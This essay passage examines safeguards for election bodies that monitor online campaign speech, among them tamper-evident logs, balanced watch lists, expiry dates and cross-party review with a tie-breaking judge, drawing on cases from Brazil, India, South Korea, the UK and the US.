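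Judges' appointments are a harder problem. If every judge appointed by a candidate or a candidate's father had stood aside in 2026, Brazil's court would have lost Nunes Marques and Mendonça, as well as Toffoli and Floriano de Azevedo Marques, whom Lula had appointed. A full bench with appointees of both sides is probably safer than the few judges who would remain, provided it quickly reviews any order a single judge issues.

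A tamper-evident log gives each entry a digital fingerprint that depends on the entry before it. If someone deletes the 40th of 100 entries, the fingerprints after it no longer match. An insider could recalculate the whole chain, so the commission should send the latest fingerprint to every party each evening. If anyone later altered the entries it covers, the recalculated fingerprint would not match the parties' copies. The log should record changes to the watch list and the threshold, when each complaint arrived, and who decided it. In South Korea, such a log would have preserved the original figures and shown who changed them, though it would not have stopped staff from entering a wrong hourly count.

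An auditor should first check which accounts the software does not monitor. If a watch list has 400 opposition accounts and 40 government ones, equal error rates do not show equal treatment, because the software checks ten times as many opposition accounts. A simple remedy is to monitor the official accounts of all candidates and let each party nominate the same number of other accounts. The auditor can also compare waiting times for similar complaints and ask rival parties to test a supplier's detector before the commission signs the contract.

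Making an agency independent can make it harder to audit. In February 2025, South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled that the national audit board had no power to inspect the election commission, because inspection by a body under the president would threaten the commission's independence. The board had been investigating irregular hiring at the commission, including the hiring of officials' relatives. The court's concern was reasonable, since a president could use an audit to intimidate the commission. An auditor who reports to the legislature and whom the opposition helped choose would avoid most of this danger.

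Brazilian law requires the electoral court to issue its campaign rules by 5 March of an election year, and the court approved its AI blackout three days before that deadline. In India, the three-hour limit for platforms took effect two months before Tamil Nadu voted, and the fact-check unit nearly started work during a national campaign. A pre-election freeze on new rules would have stopped both Indian measures.

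But a strict freeze would also have kept Brazil's court from correcting the blackout between the two rounds of October's election. A better version would bar only changes that let the authority remove more speech. Changes that protect more speech could take effect at once if they applied to every party.

Expiry dates guard against the gradual expansion of monitoring powers. The British unit's work moved from elections to a pandemic without Parliament having to approve each change. If its powers had lapsed after every election, ministers would have had to explain why they wanted it to read posts about vaccines. Legislatures often renew such powers with little debate, so the law should require a published error rate and an audit before any renewal.

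A ban on reusing collected data should name the permitted purpose and require a court order for any other use, such as investigating a threat to kill a candidate. Police will sometimes lose a useful lead as a result. The larger weakness is that a later government can repeal the ban. Deletion protects ordinary voters' posts better, because a later government can't search posts that no longer exist.

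Deletion can also protect an authority from scrutiny. In June 2025, India's election commission told officials to destroy polling-station footage 45 days after a result. It said that people had misused footage to spread malicious stories, and that 45 days is the period for challenging a result in court. Opposition parties saw this as an attempt to destroy evidence. For campaign posts, it would be reasonable to keep the log and the flagged posts until the audit and any court cases end, and to delete the rest sooner.

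### The deadlock objection

Opponents of cross-party control say it produces paralysis, and the United States is a good example. No party may hold more than three of the six seats on its Federal Election Commission, and most decisions need four votes. In June 2023, the commission split 3 to 3 on whether to even invite public comments on a proposed rule about deepfakes in campaign advertisements. It agreed to invite comments that August, after a second petition, and in September 2024 it declined to write a new rule. In spring 2025, it no longer had enough members to make decisions.

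The harm from deadlock depends on what happens when members disagree. If a post stays up unless both sides agree to remove it, deadlock protects both lawful speech and forgeries. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose reviewers from parties A and B examine flagged posts. Each votes to remove 90% of the forgeries that hurt their own party, but only 30% of those that help it. Each also wrongly votes to remove 20% of the other side's lawful posts and 2% of their own side's. A judge who breaks ties would remove 90% of forgeries and 2% of lawful posts from either side.

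| Who decides | Forgeries removed that hurt A | Forgeries removed that hurt B | A's lawful posts removed | B's lawful posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's reviewer alone | 90% | 30% | 2% | 20% |
| Both reviewers must agree | 27% | 27% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| A judge breaks ties | 86% | 86% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Requiring both reviewers to agree before removing a post almost eliminates wrongful removals, but leaves up nearly three-quarters of the forgeries. With a judge to break ties, the system catches most forgeries and wrongly removes fewer than one in 100 of the lawful posts that reach the reviewers. The calculation assumes that the reviewers and the judge make mistakes independently. In practice, a convincing forgery or an obscure joke may fool all three, so the real figures would be worse.

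The judge would also have many disputes to settle, because the reviewers would disagree about 66% of the forgeries and 21% of the lawful posts. A commission that flags 147 posts in a whole campaign, as the UK's did, could easily manage this workload. One that flags thousands a day would have to reserve removal for the most serious posts and use corrections, which need no agreement between parties, for the rest.

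The parties may also agree too readily. Two large parties may both want to silence a newcomer who calls them equally corrupt, and no member of their shared commission would object. The judge would never see the case because there would be no tie to break. Removing posts by or about a candidate from outside the two parties should therefore require the judge's approval, even if both reviewers vote for removal.
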